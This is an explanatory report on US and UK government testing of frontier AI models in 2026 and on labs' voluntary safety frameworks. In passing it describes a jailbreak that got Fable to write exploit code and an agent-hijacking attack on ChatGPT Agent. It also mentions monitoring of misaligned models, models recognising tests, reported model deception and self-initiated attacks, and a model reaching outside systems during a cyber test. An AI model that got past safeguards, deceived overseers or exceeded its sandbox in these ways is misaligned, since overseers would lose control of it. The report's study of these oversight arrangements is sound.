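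According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. This cooperation evidently did not protect the company. The US government issued the directive after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards, which got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published its own evidence.

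The order probably rested on a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends these letters about chip sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

The restrictions lasted until June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made new promises to give government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff help and significant computing power. It also promised to quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic described these promises as building on nearly two years of joint testing, and it had been working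 with the government on the June order since the spring. But it made them on the day the restrictions ended, so the export order is a more likely immediate cause than any contract. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of the general release it had planned, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Officials would approve customers case by case, according to a news report cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but that it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The administration cleared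 the broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order was an implicit threat to every other lab and that the framework is therefore voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view and adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a lab had to do to win approval.

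How strong the threat of a shutdown must be depends partly on how long testing would delay a launch. Suppose a new model would earn Marlow, the hypothetical AI lab, $10 million a day. A ten-day delay for government testing would cost $100 million, and a shutdown as long as Fable's, about 19 days, would cost $190 million. On those figures, Marlow should accept the delay only if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 53 percentage points. But if the government tests the model while Marlow is still running its own tests, the launch is not delayed, and even a slight threat is enough. Marlow could also lose customers permanently in a shutdown, which would make it more willing to accept a delay.

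The threat of export controls explains the events of late June 2026 better than government purchasing does. But it can't explain the five testing agreements, because the labs signed all of them before the government had used export controls against a model.

### Heading off a law, or helping to write one

The first agreements came during a push for AI regulation, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. California's governor vetoed the state's AI bill a month later. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of flaws that government testers had found. Another California bill, which would require developers to disclose their testing practices, was then clearing the legislature, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). Publishing the accounts at that point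 may have helped the companies argue that voluntary testing worked. But the tests had begun months earlier, and testing had continued after the first bill failed.

The labs also want different laws. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state rules. Fear of any regulation is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's cooperation. OpenAI has more to gain from showing that the federal government already handles testing, because that strengthens its case against separate state laws.

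Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" gives a less flattering explanation, which is that large labs that help write a voluntary scheme can shape it to suit themselves, gain official approval and make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. The framework's secrecy supports this explanation, because the biggest developers saw a draft and most others did not. The exemption for open-weight models is evidence against it, because Meta, Nvidia and others can release such models without the review that burdens OpenAI and Anthropic.

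### What the testers found

Government testers know things that labs do not, especially about weapons and foreign hackers, and labs give up little to get their help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides the best evidence that a lab benefits.

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws, which at first looked harmless because other protections blocked them. When the testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

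British testers worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI let them see unreleased versions of the safeguards, use models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests, and closed gaps that could let dangerous material through unchecked. The British institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

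These improvements reached products that the public uses, but it is harder to judge how much they reduced the danger. The testers had help that no real attacker would get, so some of the flaws might never have been exploited. OpenAI also ran other testing, including campaigns of more than 5,000 hours, and might have found some of the flaws without the government. The main accounts come from the company and the testers, who both want the partnership to look worthwhile. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to the companies' own posts.

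The changes of June 2026 are easier to see but may have achieved less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the change inconvenienced many users and reduced the danger very little. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, which makes the purpose of the shutdown less clear.

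CAISI has not said how many of its 40-odd evaluations led a lab to change a model. The public may learn less in future, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implement the new order.

### Britain tests without buying much

The British government buys far less from American labs than the US government does, and it cannot stop them from exporting their models. Yet OpenAI gave British government testers very detailed access, and Anthropic had them examine Fable before its launch. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that the two companies' work with government researchers in both countries had included access to models, classifiers and training data. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations as voluntary and intended to help governments understand AI's risks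 and developers make their systems more secure.

This is the best evidence that labs will accept government testing without the incentive of large contracts. Skilled testers seem to be useful to a lab, and the lab gains some credibility when it can tell customers and politicians that two governments have examined its model.

The British case, however, still depends partly on American pressure. The two institutes have worked together since the first agreements, and a lab that has already prepared a model for one can let the other test it with little extra work. Britain could also pass its own law, and the labs want to sell to British companies.

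Britain's institute has also kept publishing. Shortly before the White House meeting in August, 高 reports, it warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and had carried out attacks on their own initiative. But its access may now depend partly on Washington. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished framework stops labs from sharing covered models with foreign governments. The June export order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable, which on its face included the British testers who had examined it a few weeks earlier.

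## Which safety practices reached AI labs with no money attached?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, almost two years before it signed with the Pentagon. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels" for its models, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). No grant or contract required the policy. Labs have also adopted safety cases from British nuclear and military practice, testing software called Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a risk management framework from NIST. Public money paid for much of the work behind all four practices, but the funding placed no conditions on the labs.

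### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

The biosafety levels grew out of the P1 to P4 containment levels in NIH's gene-splicing rules. They have had their own manual since 1984. The latest version, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, only gives advice and states that it was not intended as a regulatory document.

Enforcement comes from elsewhere, such as the Select Agent rules for laboratories that hold listed germs and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's inspection checklist for level 3 laboratories cites the manual. Inspectors record whether, at least once a year, the laboratory has confirmed that air flows inward, tested its alarms, certified its safety cabinets and sealed any cracks.

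| | US biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 | AI Safety Levels in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | The microbe and the planned work | What a model can do | Labels for protections already in place |
| What level 3 requires | Inward airflow, working alarms, certified cabinets | Security against most thieves, and expert attempts to defeat the safeguards | At least the existing level 3 protections |
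| Levels above that | Written for microbes that exist | Anthropic would define them later | No list of controls, only a "strong argument" for safety |
| Who checks | Federal inspectors, where the laboratory holds listed agents | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| If precautions are missing | The government can suspend the laboratory's registration | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic decides, and explains itself in a public report |

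Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels, with stricter precautions for greater danger. It could have learned this from the manual alone, which anyone can read. The method of tying each level to tests of a model came from people outside government. Anthropic thanked the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, for their help. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute now called CAISI, so expertise also moved from private research into government.

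Anthropic admitted at the start that the comparison with biology had a weakness, since the highest biosafety levels deal with known pathogens and the higher AI levels would apply to systems that nobody had built. In May 2025 the company first applied its level 3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. It found them affordable, but it never fully defined level 4.

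In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped using its safety levels to plan for future models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, uses the levels only to describe existing protections. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable models. It now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its model will not cause a catastrophe, and lets the developer choose the evidence.

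By then the idea had spread through imitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and by early 2026 they were among 11 companies that had followed its example, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the EU then began requiring frontier developers to publish such policies. An advisory manual for microbiologists thus helped shape AI law, although little of its content carried over.

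### Safety cases, from reactors to training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, an engineer might claim that a reactor can run safely until its next inspection. The engineer would then divide this into smaller claims, such as claims about the pressure vessel or the cooling pumps, and support each with test results or calculations.

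British nuclear site licences require operators to produce safety cases. The regulator's specialists examine them and can withhold permission for the work. Britain's Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for military equipment, under Defence Standard 00-56.

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and left about 40% of the identified hazards open. People had been reassured by the document even though nobody had done the analysis properly.

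The AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, began adapting safety cases to AI in 2024. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute published templates written with outside researchers. One, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Another, with the non-profit Redwood Research, covers the argument that a lab's monitoring would stop a model that tried to cause harm. The institute also gives grants for AI safety research, which helps build a group of specialists outside the labs.

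Labs adopted safety cases in stages. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that safety case methods had inspired how it judged models and safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that a company body would review a safety case before the company widely released certain models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One of its eight supporting claims is that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of its training process and direct tests. It also lists reasons the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

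OpenAI moved later and faster, announcing in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of this kind continues and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

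OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a process that included safety cases by November 18. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

The incident explains OpenAI's timing better than the British research does. Utilities likewise set up INPO only after Three Mile Island, although the naval methods it drew on were decades old. The British institute's templates and former lab staff may have made safety cases easier to adopt, but OpenAI cites other industries as its model, and no published account traces its decision to the British institute.

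### A shared tool and a shared vocabulary

The AI Security Institute released Inspect as free, open-source software in May 2024. A tester supplies tasks and a way to score the answers. Inspect gives the tasks to a model, lets it use tools such as a command line inside a sealed-off computer, and logs each step. Testers can run the same test on models from different companies and check each other's results.

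The evidence of use is strongest for Anthropic, which in 2025 used Inspect to build Petri, its open-source tool for probing models for bad behaviour. The public library of Inspect tests includes several that Google DeepMind designed to measure dangerous abilities, but this does not show that Google DeepMind uses Inspect for its own release decisions. METR switched to Inspect from its own software. OpenAI published a separate testing tool in 2023.

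Inspect probably spread because it saves work. A lab that uses it does not have to build and maintain its own basic testing software, and outside testers can run the lab's tests without rewriting them. But Inspect does not determine which dangers a lab tests for, what score is too high or what the lab does next, so a lab could use it and still release a model regardless of the results.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is even less demanding. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST organised it around four activities for companies: assigning responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), working out where harm could arise ("map"), testing for it ("measure") and acting on the results ("manage").

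Microsoft and Google have used the four headings of NIST's framework to describe their own work. In 2025 Google also reported that an outside evaluator had rated the governance of its cloud AI business "mature" against the framework. This is one of the few independent checks on record, but it covered only governance in one part of the company, and Google itself announced the result. NIST does not certify anyone, and because the framework sets no minimum level of safety, it is hard to say what failing it would mean.

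OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, inform how the company handles serious risks. OpenAI wrote the document to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and the California law requires large developers to explain how they use recognised standards. References to standards in such documents are therefore partly legal compliance, and weak evidence that norms have spread from research to industry. Like ISO 9001, ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its work, so a certificate does little to show whether a particular model is safe.

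### What the labs left behind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) measured how much of ordinary risk management had reached the labs by scoring 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That July, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, had also published low marks, with Anthropic highest at 35% and OpenAI second at 33%. These ratings are based mainly on what companies publish, so a lab could score badly despite good private practices or score well while ignoring a well-written policy.

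Independent inspection is the clearest example of a safety practice that has not reached AI labs. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections across 230 registered institutions, about a fifth of them commercial or private. No government inspector has a similar right to enter an AI lab and check its safeguards. Labs can refuse the government's testing agreements. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

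Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. A trust that elects most of the company's board must approve the reviewers and can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms but cannot stop a model's release. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

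In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Its next risk report is due by about February 2027, so it may soon face its first required outside review. METR has already examined some of Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot easily judge who was right.

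OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, describes a pilot in which METR and three other research groups examine the company's models and safeguards. They work in a secure space on site, under rules on talking to employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is closer to INPO's plant evaluations than anything labs had tried before. But INPO's inspectors came from an organisation that every nuclear utility belonged to, while OpenAI chose its assessors and can end the pilot.

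Biology laboratories also have a stricter duty to report accidents. A laboratory that holds listed agents must immediately report any theft, loss or release, including an exposure of its own staff. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases that regulators could learn from, none of which led to illness or spread outside a laboratory.

Anthropic's policy gives staff protected ways to report breaches and requires the company to tell its board about serious ones, but lets the company decide whether to tell the public. California has partly filled this gap since January 2026 by requiring large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, which the borrowed practices had not required.

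The AI labs also did not give anyone outside the power to stop their work. The Select Agent regulators can suspend or cancel a laboratory's registration, though they did neither in 2024. OpenAI built a system that can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but OpenAI itself gives that order. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

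### When labs loosened their commitments

Because the labs wrote these commitments themselves, they could change them. Anthropic records its changes and the reasons for them more fully than most labs do, which makes its history the easiest to follow.

| Date | Earlier commitment | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after at most three months of improvements to a model | Six months | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
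| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dropped | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security against all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | More insiders excluded | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was the likelier danger |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped | Less careful rivals would carry on |
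| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Several of these changes came when a commitment was about to become inconvenient. Anthropic extended the three-month deadline after missing it by three days, a lapse it disclosed itself. It narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied level 3 protections.

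The February 2026 rewrite came at a more awkward time. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement, although Anthropic had already started publishing reports on much the same risk.

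The most important loss was Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The promise allowed exceptions only in extreme emergencies. Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same danger. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent protection.

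Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for going further. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

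Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a costly threshold. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse. They write that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework" under the new system of public goals and risk reports.

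Anthropic has met some of its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic tested the system by comparing it with the results of its public bug bounties, but the company both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Competition weakens voluntary commitments in this way even if every lab would prefer to keep them. Biology laboratories face less pressure to abandon the Select Agent rules, because a domestic rival that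 ignored them would be breaking the law.

A lab can still pause without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, the company was doing much of what the commitment had described. But it chose the length and terms of the pause and can end it without anyone else's agreement.
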